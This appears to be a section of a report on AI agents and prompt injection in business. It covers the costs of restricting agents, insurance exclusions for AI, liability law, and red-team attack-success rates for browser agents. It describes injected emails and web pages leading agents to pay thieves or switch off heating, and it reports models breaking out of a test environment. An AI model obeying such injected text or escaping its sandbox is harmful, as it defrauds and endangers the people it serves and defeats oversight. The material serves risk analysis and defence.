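The economic case against restricting agents is that a company that bans them is sure to lose whatever time they would save its employees each week, while the attack the ban is meant to prevent may never come. Meanwhile, competitors who accept the risk will learn how to use agents, and some of the company's own staff will use them anyway, without supervision.

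Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, bases part of this case on what happened with ChatGPT. Some companies banned it when it was new, but employees kept trying to use it, and three years later most organisations had adopted something similar. On this view, companies that ban OpenClaw will go to the trouble of enforcing a rule that they later abandon.

The building company can estimate when the economic argument succeeds. Suppose the accounts assistant saves the clerk five hours a week if it makes payments itself, and four if it only drafts them for the clerk to approve. The clerk works 50 weeks a year, and the clerk's time is worth £20 an hour. As before, two malicious emails a year succeed, and each payment is limited to £500. The clerk catches one of the two false payments when approving the drafts.

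| | Assistant pays | Assistant drafts, clerk approves |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved in a year | £5,000 | £4,000 |
| Expected loss in a year | £1,000 | £500 |
| Net benefit | £4,000 | £3,500 |

The opponents of restriction are right in this case, because removing the payment tool would cost the company £500 a year more than it would save, and the worst loss from any one payment is small.

If the £500 limit were removed and the account held £150,000, a single successful email could cost as much as the assistant saves in 30 years. The clerk might miss a false payment of £380, but would be much more likely to notice one for the entire balance. The restriction would clearly be worth the £1,000 a year it costs in lost time.

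In the general argument, the choice is between having an agent and having none, but most of the advice on prompt injection takes away only a permission. In the second column, the company still keeps £4,000 of the £5,000 in time saved. Only a flat ban such as Kakao's removes the whole saving, and even then the employer may offer another tool.

The history of ChatGPT supports critics of bans less than Adversa AI suggests. In 2023 Samsung banned employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools and threatened to discipline anyone who broke the rule, Fortune (2023) reported. In February 2026, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and Hanwha Aerospace were still keeping outside AI services off their internal networks, according to Dong-A Ilbo. These companies handle technology that matters to national security, and they evidently thought the ban worth the drawbacks. Even for companies that later adopted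 ChatGPT, an early ban could have been sensible, because they may have gained a business contract and better controls by waiting.

The evidence on the benefits of agents doesn't settle much. McKinsey found that 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some effect on their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025, although agents had become more common at large companies over the same year. This doesn't prove that agents add nothing to profit.

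That would be going too far, because the question covered all AI, and the rise in agent use was too small to move the result much. Large organisations made up 37% of the respondents whose company's size McKinsey reported. If the extra 13% of large organisations using agents had all begun to see an effect on profit, the overall share would have risen by only about five percentage points. A company whose gains grew from small to large would also have answered yes in both years, so its growth would not show in the result.

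The evidence on losses has a similar gap. The Cloud Security Alliance reports how many organisations lost money but not how much, so a company that spent £200 on a consultant after an incident could count the same as one that lost its main database. Without the amounts, nobody can subtract the losses from the gains to tell whether agents have paid for themselves.

McKinsey's high performers are better evidence on whether restrictions stop companies from benefiting. In most parts of the business, they were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and much more likely to be working on the risk of unauthorised actions. There were only 92 of them, and successful companies may have more money for both agents and controls. Still, if limits on agents removed their value, the companies that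 profit most from AI would probably have fewer limits.

The economic argument is therefore strong against banning all agents, or against restricting permissions that risk only small, reversible harm. It is a weak reason to grant a permission that could ruin the company. Saving an hour of the clerk's time each week doesn't justify that risk, and a competitor who takes it may just have been lucky so far.

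### Approved alternatives and narrower permissions

An employer that bans a popular tool can offer staff another one. 장 (2026) reported in *스웨덴 정부, 챗GPT·클로드 막고 코파일럿은 허용…이유는* that the Swedish government offices moved in October 2026 to block employees' access to ChatGPT and Claude while allowing Microsoft's Copilot. The offices were worried that sensitive information might leak through outside services they had no formal contract with, and they wanted to control the use of unverified AI answers in official work.

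An official who wants help with a letter can now use Copilot, so they have less reason to break the rule. As with Gartner's exception for Edge, a contract with a trusted vendor helps protect data but doesn't prevent prompt injection, so Copilot still needs limits on what it can read and do.

Vendors also quickly offered substitutes for OpenClaw. The Information named Nvidia, Perplexity and Genspark among the companies with business versions. Genspark runs its agent on a separate virtual computer in Microsoft's cloud, so any malware the agent downloads should stay there. Like any sandbox, this protects the clerk's own files but not an email or bank account that the clerk connects to the agent.

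*오픈AI 모델 보안 사고 파장…미국 은행, AI 근무 시간까지 제한* (김, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that some large and medium-sized American banks began restricting which systems their agents could reach after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. The banks were also considering ways to force an agent to stop in an emergency, and some had limited their agents' working hours.

If the building company's assistant can run only during working hours, while the clerk is at a desk, a thief has a few hours instead of a weekend, and the clerk may notice in time to call the bank. The company loses little, since few suppliers need to be paid on a Sunday.

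Some of the Chinese notices required approval for OpenClaw instead of banning it. An employee with a good reason to use it could ask, and the employer would learn which tasks people wanted an agent for. Asking staff to report existing installations can also work, but probably only if they don't expect punishment. A clerk who expects to be fired for admitting to using the program will delete it before the inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

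All of these measures plausibly reduce unsanctioned use, but there seems to be no good before-and-after count for any of them. An employer with several offices could get one fairly easily by offering an approved agent in half of the offices, keeping the same ban everywhere, and comparing how many computers connect to forbidden services over the next three months. The count would miss agents on home computers, so the employer would also need to check for logins to work accounts from devices it doesn't manage.

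## Insurance exclusions and liability for AI agents

An employer can discipline a clerk who installs a forbidden agent, but faces no penalty itself for ignoring advice from the NCSC or Gartner. Insurers could put some pressure on it. If they won't cover losses from a particular use of language models, the company has to bear them itself or give up that use. Customers and lenders add to this pressure, since many of them deal only with companies that have liability insurance.

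Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI. A policy that covers accidents in general also covers those a language model causes, unless it excludes them. Insurers call this "silent" cover. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* compares it to older policies that paid for hacking losses because they didn't exclude them. Insurers later excluded hacking and sold separate cyber insurance, and they have begun to do the same with AI.

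### Verisk's exclusions

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. American insurers rely heavily on standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. ISO wrote three exclusions for generative AI that insurers could attach to these policies starting in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed their full text.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI | Example at the building company |
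|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A model misreads a site plan and the crew digs through a neighbour's drain |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes libel | A model writes an advertisement with a false claim about a rival |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work | A wall built to a model's measurements falls down a year later |

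All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Any language model fits that definition, whatever its permissions.

Insurers don't have to adopt the forms. An insurer that wants one files it with state regulators and can then attach it to all, some or none of its customers' policies. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool".

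Adoption of generative AI exclusions is hard to count. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level filing records for these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that filed one form in 40 states could account for 40 of those records. The headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) refers to policies, but the article cites only the same count of filings. It also reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W. R. Berkley had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April.

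Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the AI exclusions, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Insurance Journal, 2026). In Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, lawyers for policyholders still described the rollout as limited. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading and that most customers hadn't checked their policies. Regulators are unlikely to stop the exclusions, since they rejected fewer than 1% of those filed in early 2026.

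When an insurer attaches CG 40 47, the words "arising out of" matter most. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage told Rosanes that if a contractor uses AI for only one estimate on a job, and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

The exclusion does not match the advice on prompt injection well. None of the agencies would object to a model that drafts an estimate for a builder to check, yet the exclusion could leave the builder uninsured for the result. It makes no difference in the case of the accounts assistant, which can empty the company's bank account, because general liability insurance never covered that loss. The exclusion does match the advice in a case like the care home, where hidden text on a weather page makes an agent turn off the heating. An injured resident's claim would arise out of generative AI, so a care home with CG 40 47 on its policy would probably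 have to pay the claim itself.

### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion it calls "absolute". It applies to directors and officers insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers; errors and omissions insurance, which covers clients' claims about professional mistakes; and fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage benefit plans. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as form PC 51380, along with a separate Berkley exclusion that extends to general liability.

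National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the main wording of Berkley's exclusion, which removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The exclusion applies to use "by any person or entity", not only the policyholder. If a client sues an accountant for paying a false invoice that a fraudster wrote with ChatGPT, Berkley could argue that it owes nothing, even if the accountant has never used a language model.

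A court might not read the exclusion that broadly, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. Customers will probably make this argument about definitions broad enough to include predictive text, according to National Law Review. But the exclusion also specifically applies to a failure to detect someone else's AI content and to a company's own policies on AI, according to Insurance Journal. So a company that forbade AI agents could still be uninsured if someone sued over how it had written or applied the ban.

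Another insurer, Hamilton Select, excludes professional liability claims that involve the use of generative AI "by the insured". That wording is also broad, but an accountant who keeps language models away from clients' work stays covered. The exclusion therefore gives accountants a reason to restrict their use of language models, which Berkley's wording doesn't reliably do.

### A stolen payment and four policies

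Suppose an American building company uses the accounts assistant, and the false "correction" in the timber yard's email is for $38,000. (A $380 theft would be smaller than the deductible, the part of each loss that the company pays itself.) The assistant reads the email and sends the money to the thief.

| Policy | What it normally covers | The stolen $38,000 | Effect of an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
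| General liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property | Not covered | None |
| Cyber | Attacks on computer systems and data breaches | Doubtful | Could remove the claim, but such exclusions seem rare in cyber policies |
| Crime | Theft from the company and fraud against it | Doubtful, but the best chance | Could remove the claim |
| Professional liability | Clients' claims about mistakes in professional work | Not covered | None, unless the assistant was handling a client's money |

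The general liability policy is clear, because the company has injured nobody and damaged no physical property. It has lost its own money.

A cyber policy often covers a loss only if there was a security failure or unauthorised access to the company's systems. The insurer could argue that there was neither, because the assistant was authorised to read the inbox and use the bank account, and the thief only sent an email. Jeremy King, a lawyer at Lowenstein Sandler (2025), called prompt injection a "prime example of a new gray area" for this reason. He was discussing attacks that trick a public chatbot into revealing data, but the same problem arises here. The company could reply that the thief used the assistant to access a bank account without authorisation, and nobody knows which argument would win.

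Some cyber insurers have reduced doubt about coverage by mentioning AI explicitly. Leung and colleagues list additions from Coalition and Axa XL, and expect prompt injection to remain mainly a matter for cyber insurance. However, a policy may cover the cost of investigating an attack but not the stolen money, and Coalition warns that cyber insurance doesn't always cover impersonation fraud. According to Big "I"'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, cyber cover has stayed largely intact, while sweeping AI exclusions are appearing in other policies, including crime policies.

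A crime policy has several parts, and the thief's email doesn't fit any of them perfectly:

- Employee theft cover requires a thief on the staff. Wells (2026), in *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime*, notes that policies commonly define an employee as a "natural person", so the assistant isn't one.
- Computer fraud cover applies when someone uses a computer to cause a transfer fraudulently. The thief arguably did exactly that.
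- Funds transfer fraud cover applies when a bank receives fraudulent instructions. The bank received a valid request from software that the company had authorised, so an insurer could say that the instruction was genuine.
- Social engineering cover applies when a fraudster tricks the company into paying. It may require that the fraudster deceived an employee, and again the assistant isn't one.

American courts have already disagreed about whether computer fraud insurance covers losses when humans are tricked. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), staff at an oil company changed a supplier's bank details after a fraudulent phone call and email. A federal appeals court found no cover, because the email was only incidental to payments that staff had authorised. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a manufacturer sent about $834,000 to a thief who posed as a supplier by email, and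 a different appeals court found that the policy covered the loss.

The building company's claim might be stronger than either, because no clerk made a decision between the email and the payment. But the claim could fail on the argument that the company had told the assistant to pay whatever the emails said was due.

Wells, of the insurance broker WTW, reports that crime insurers say the use of AI won't affect claims they would otherwise pay. A company should still get this in writing. Wells recommends checking that the policy doesn't require a natural person to have given the fraudulent instruction. A policy without that requirement would protect a company defrauded by someone using an AI system, but the building company also needs its policy to cover fraud that deceives an AI system. According to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026), one property firm tried to insure its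 AI agent as a regular employee and had to take out a special policy instead.

Professional liability insurance matters only if someone else's money is involved. If an accounting firm ran the assistant for the building company and lost the $38,000, the building company could claim against the firm. The firm's insurer would probably pay if its policy didn't mention AI and an accountant had approved the payment. If nobody had approved it, coverage is less clear, because the insurer could question whether a professional made a mistake at all. If the policy included Berkley's or Hamilton's exclusion, the firm would not be covered in either case.

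### Whether exclusions reward safer permissions

A blanket exclusion treats an assistant that can pay anyone the same as one that only drafts payments for a clerk. The insurer gives a company no credit for removing the payment tool, so the company seems to have no reason to remove it.

The company still has a reason to limit its losses, because it keeps any money it doesn't lose. If the figures in the earlier example are in dollars, an assistant that could make small payments saved $5,000 a year in time and lost $1,000 to fraud, while one that only drafted payments saved $4,000 and lost $500. Suppose an insurer offers to cover the fraud and sets premiums equal to the expected losses. If it doesn't ask about permissions and half its customers use each version, it charges everyone $750 a year.

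| | Net benefit if the assistant pays | Net benefit if it only drafts | Advantage of letting it pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses excluded | $4,000 | $3,500 | $500 |
| Same $750 premium for everyone | $4,250 | $3,250 | $1,000 |
| Premium of $1,000 or $500, depending on permissions | $4,000 | $3,500 | $500 |

Offering everyone cheap insurance makes riskier AI agents more attractive, because the insurer's other customers pay for part of the losses. An exclusion discourages risky agents more effectively by leaving the company to pay for those losses itself, although it offers no discount for safer ones. It is a weaker deterrent when a loss would exceed everything the company owns. A company with $50,000 can't pay a $2 million claim from an injured customer, so its owners may worry only about the first $50,000.

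An exclusion also affects how a company uses an AI assistant only if the company knows about it. Brokers are still warning customers to check their policies, so some companies may be acting on the mistaken belief that they are covered.

Insurers may prefer a blanket exclusion, largely regardless of any one customer's permissions, because the same fraud can succeed against many customers at once. In the earlier example, a fraud that would have fooled clerks at ten of 1,000 companies worked on 600 that used the same model. At $38,000 each, an insurer covering all of them would face claims of $22.8 million instead of $380,000. Leung and colleagues consider customers' dependence on a few AI developers the only new problem for insurers among the difficult cases they study. They found no product that protects an insurer's whole set of customers against it. An insurer worried about this may refuse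 cover even to companies with good controls.

### Cover that depends on an audit

Some insurance depends on how a company uses AI. According to Leung and colleagues, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million of liability cover tied to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

AIUC-1 is a set of requirements for AI agents, several of which concern prompt injection. Outside testers must attack the agent with malicious inputs, and the company must monitor for such inputs when the agent is in use. The company must also have safeguards that limit the agent's use of tools and prevent it from taking unauthorised actions. A company that wants insurance cover tied to the standard therefore has to spend money on protections that would bring it no insurance benefit under an ordinary exclusion.

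Most of this is mitigation, since an accounts assistant could keep its payment tool and still pass if it resisted the testers' attacks and stayed within its limits. The limits matter more than the test results because a spending cap set at the bank would still work against an attack worded in a way that no tester had tried.

The agent's developer may also hold the certificate when the danger comes from the customer's settings. A building company could buy a certified assistant and connect it to an account with no payment limit. To prevent this, an insurer would have to inspect the building company too.

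AIUC is a managing general agent, which means it sells and manages policies for insurers who carry most of the risk. It earns money from selling cover, and it also wrote the standard customers must meet. The insurers have a reason to demand a strict standard, but they have very little claims history to judge it by. None of the AI policies that Leung and colleagues studied has a published record of losses over time.

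The study by Leung and colleagues is also the best evidence on whether insurers reward safer permissions. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public materials rather than the contracts. AIUC appeared to cover 44 of the threats, more than any other product. But no product expressly covered or excluded Willison's lethal trifecta, and none seemed to base its price on how an agent is configured. A company therefore has no visible discount to gain by removing one part of the trifecta. Leung and colleagues suggest that insurers should ask about the trifecta when deciding whom to insure and on what conditions.

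Cover sold through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, doesn't necessarily involve an audit. Testudo, which sells Lloyd's-backed policies, promised to avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Its policy covers other people's financial losses, injuries and property damage from AI output. This would help the care home with a claim from its injured resident, but wouldn't cover the building company's loss of its own $38,000. Testudo's co-founder, whose business would have benefited, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately.

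Separate AI liability cover weakens the pressure on companies to give up risky uses of AI agents, because a company that loses its general liability cover for AI can buy it back without changing the agent's permissions. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026.

A few policies already contain the most promising terms. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the building company declared its assistant as a tool for sorting invoices and later let it pay them, the payments would not be covered. This term works as a use restriction with a financial penalty. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read strictly, that exclusion applies to every language model.

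Crime insurers could similarly require a phone call to a known number, a precaution they are already familiar with and which Wells calls the best way to check a change of bank details. An insurer could cover an agent's payments only to accounts that a person had checked this way. Anyone could verify afterwards whether the call took place, which is much easier than agreeing on whether a model was sufficiently resistant to prompt injection.

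Insurers appear to be starting to consider how companies manage their use of AI. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, said that people in the industry were considering companies' AI policies, access controls and staff training, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Analysts of insurers' filings told Big “I” that they expect some AI exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for "disclosed and auditable AI use".

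### Responsibility for what an agent tells people

Insurance matters more when a company owes money to someone else. Suppose hidden text in an email makes a building company's AI accounts assistant email a homeowner, from the company's real address, to say that the company's bank details have changed. The homeowner sends $12,000 to the thief. The building company might want to blame the assistant.

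In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

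British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the website over another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

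The decision is well known despite the small sum involved, but it doesn't bind other courts, and nobody had attacked the chatbot. It is good evidence that a company can't avoid liability by treating its software as an independent contractor, but it doesn't establish that a company is liable for every false statement an attacker extracts from a model. The tribunal found negligence, so a company that had taken reasonable care might have won.

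### Whether ignoring advice is negligent

Negligence generally requires that the defendant owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm. A court can treat voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have known and done, though ignoring it isn't automatically a failure to take reasonable care, as breaking a safety law may be.

The homeowner could best use the published advice to show that the danger was foreseeable. After the NCSC's December 2025 post and the Five Eyes guide, a company could hardly claim that nobody had warned it about agents that read emails from strangers. The advice is less useful for showing exactly what the company should have done, because the phrases "may not be a good use case" and "low-risk" leave much to the company's judgment.

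American courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote this as B < PL, meaning that a defendant is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). English courts weigh similar factors without the formula.

Suppose two malicious emails a year get the assistant to send false bank details, and one homeowner in four pays $12,000. The expected loss is 2 × 0.25 × $12,000 = $6,000 a year. Ordinary software that blocks any message containing an unapproved account number might cost $500 a year, so the company would struggle to justify not using it. If the only effective precaution were to stop using AI for email, and that cost $20,000 a year, the company would have the better case under the formula.

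Unlike a blanket exclusion, this test rewards the company for limiting the assistant's permissions, even if an attack later succeeds. But the reward is unpredictable, because the company learns whether its precautions were sufficient only after someone has been harmed and a court has reviewed the case, perhaps years later.

A company also can't escape liability just because its competitors take the same risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, and few other tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owners responsible for the cargo lost in a storm, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If most building companies let agents send bank details unchecked, that would be some evidence in the company's favour, but it wouldn't decide the case.

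Negligence law offers little remedy for the original $38,000 theft, because the company harmed only itself. Its shareholders might sue the directors who approved the payment tool, but courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, even bad ones.

### Losses that vendors pass to their customers

The building company probably can't recover much of the homeowner's $12,000 from the assistant's vendor, because software vendors' contracts commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. At $100 a month, that limit is $1,200, so the company would have to pay the other $10,800 even if the vendor accepted full responsibility.

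The large AI developers promise to compensate business customers for some claims, but Leung and colleagues describe these promises as narrow and mainly useful for intellectual property disputes. They may cover a claim that a model copied a photograph, but probably not losses caused by a model obeying a thief's email.

Warnings also help vendors, because a use restriction in a vendor's guide can shift losses to the customer even if it prevents none. OpenAI told business customers not to use Atlas with confidential or production data, so a customer who lost money by doing so would have been in a weak position to complain.

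Financial companies are making similar choices. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the brokerage Robinhood offers accounts for customers' AI agents that keep the agent's funds separate, limit what it can do and include a kill switch. The customer still bears the risk. The design is fairly good because the customer can lose only the money in the separate account. But that limit also gives Robinhood less reason to spend money on protecting the agent from attacks.

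Big customers can negotiate their contracts, and Bloomberg Law recommends asking vendors for compensation clauses and requiring them to carry insurance. A building company that pays $100 a month will usually have to accept the vendor's terms or choose another product. Some national laws let courts strike out unfair limits on liability, but a lawsuit over $10,800 may cost more than it recovers.

### The EU's new product liability rules

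The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive limits what vendors can do with such contracts. It applies, through member states' national laws, to products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a vendor's servers. Some of its other rules could matter a great deal for prompt injection:

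- A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its cybersecurity, where this affects safety.
- A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as an attacker, helped cause the damage.
- A manufacturer can be liable if it fails to supply updates needed to keep a product safe.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.
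- A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude this liability.

If the care home were in Germany, the injured resident could claim against the company that made the heating agent. The company might argue that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. The directive allows a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, but only for defects that nobody could have discovered. Researchers have known about prompt injection since 2022, so this defence looks weak. The company would do better to argue that the agent was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

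A court might answer that a safer agent was easy to make, since ordinary software could have kept the heating above 18 degrees regardless of the model's output. The directive therefore gives manufacturers a good reason to restrict permissions. A warning in the manual wouldn't by itself make a defective product safe.

The directive doesn't cover most of the losses that companies fear from agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Someone whose AI agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, but PocketOS couldn't claim for its lost business database, nor could the building company for its stolen money, which is a purely financial loss. The directive also exempts free open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. That might protect a volunteer who contributed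 to OpenClaw, but not a company that sold a product built on it.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

### Claims so far

No court appears to have published a judgment on who bears the loss when an AI agent obeys a prompt injection, though lawsuits have mentioned the attack. In 2025, the medical search company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract confidential instructions from OpenEvidence's system. That complaint was about trade secrets and an attacker who typed the prompts directly, so a ruling on it would do little to settle who bears the loss when an injection causes a company's agent to pay the wrong person.

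Insurers may have paid or refused claims privately, since most settlements never become public. Public evidence of losses is weak. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that malicious websites caused "financial losses", but an AI system wrote the summary, which relies on Zscaler's research. The payments in Zscaler's tests came from an agent Zscaler had built.

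Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the new exclusions. Most AI lawsuits had concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. She expects the first disputes over AI exclusions to involve directors and officers or errors and omissions policies, the kinds that Berkley's exclusion applies to. A theft like the building company's would more likely reach court as a dispute over a crime policy, and the judge might have to decide whether a thief can deceive a computer program.

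## Browser agents' attack rates and the case for lifting restrictions

A company that stopped using language models for a task, because an agency advised it to or because no insurer would cover the losses, will probably want to resume at some point. Its staff can point out that models have improved. In Anthropic's published tests of Claude in a browser, dozens of attacks succeeded in November 2025 and none did in July 2026. Whether that justifies lifting a restriction depends on what the tests measured and what had to change before the restriction could be lifted.

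### What the restrictions are waiting for

Gartner told companies to block AI browsers "for now" but named no test that a browser could pass to end the block, so in practice a company that follows the advice has to wait for Gartner to change it.

In the Five Eyes guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that until "security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. This condition applies to how organisations plan, not to the guide's limit to low-risk tasks, which appears some twenty pages earlier and has no end condition.

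David C's post for the NCSC doesn't mention when its advice should end either, but an end point matters less there because the advice is conditional. He advises reconsidering a use if the system can't tolerate the risk that remains after protection. If the building company's bank lowers the payment limit far enough, that risk becomes tolerable and the advice no longer applies to the accounts assistant. The NCSC doesn't have to announce the change, but somebody has to work out the risk.

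Meta's Rule of Two sets the clearest condition for lifting restrictions, keeping them in place until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. That may never happen. In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company also called "deterministic security guarantees", or promises that an attack will always fail, "challenging". Its stated goal is an agent that people can trust as they would a highly competent colleague who knows about security.

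If OpenAI is right, a restriction that lasts until someone solves prompt injection would be permanent. That seems too strict, since companies let clerks pay invoices within limits even though fraudsters can fool clerks too.

### Attack rates in 2025 and early 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates for the browser extension that lets its Claude models operate web pages. The attacker was Anthropic's own automated system, which the company calls adaptive because it tries and combines many techniques known to work, and it had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, it succeeded in 8.0% of attempts without added safeguards and in 1.4% with improved safeguards.

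Each figure came from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the 1.4% rate represents about 30 to 45 successful attacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rounded the rate to 1% and described it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

The same model did much worse in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes the attacks as "very strong." A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts got through 63% of the time. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

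The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A building company that read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model use its bank's website.

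These models are now out of date, but the results are still useful because they include rates for different numbers of attempts.

### The system cards of summer and autumn 2026

On 24 July, Anthropic published its test results for Claude Opus 5 in a *System Card* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

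The zero attack rate is impressive, but it applies to Anthropic's own software. A company that uses its own code to connect the same model to a browser may not have the same safeguards.

VentureBeat reported that for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) work on 129 web environments kept out of the model's training. Opus 5 was tested on the same number of environments, so Anthropic probably used the same ones. Zero successful attacks would be much stronger evidence that Opus 5 resists prompt injection if the red-teamers wrote new attacks for it than if they reused attacks that had worked on an older model.

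Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. When tested as an agent, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. A buyer should therefore read the detailed results before concluding that the newer model is safer.

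OpenAI's figures are higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on the Sol version of the model, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. When OpenAI's automated attacker typed instructions to Sol directly, it succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the building company, because its accounts assistant reads strangers' emails.

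| Model | What the agent did | Who ran or published the test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Used a browser | Anthropic, with its own adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attempts, or 1.4% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.5 | General test | Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operated a screen | Anthropic | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% without safeguards |
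| Opus 4.8 (2026) | Wrote code | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's adaptive tool | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | General test | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Used a browser | Anthropic | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | General test | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Read content through tools | OpenAI | Average over its tests | 3.77% |

The last column can't be used to rank the models by safety, because Sol's 3.77% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different attacks and different numbers of attempts. The best comparison in the table is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, where the rate fell by more than half.

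### From one attempt to many

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Gray Swan found that a single prompt injection attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in 10 attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so repeated attempts helped the attacker less than independence would predict.

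One possible explanation is that only some scenarios are vulnerable. Suppose each attempt works 7.5% of the time in 63 of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 37. On average, a single attempt would then succeed 4.7% of the time, ten attempts would succeed at least once 34% of the time, and 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. These rates are very close to what Gray Swan found, though other explanations could fit the three numbers equally well.

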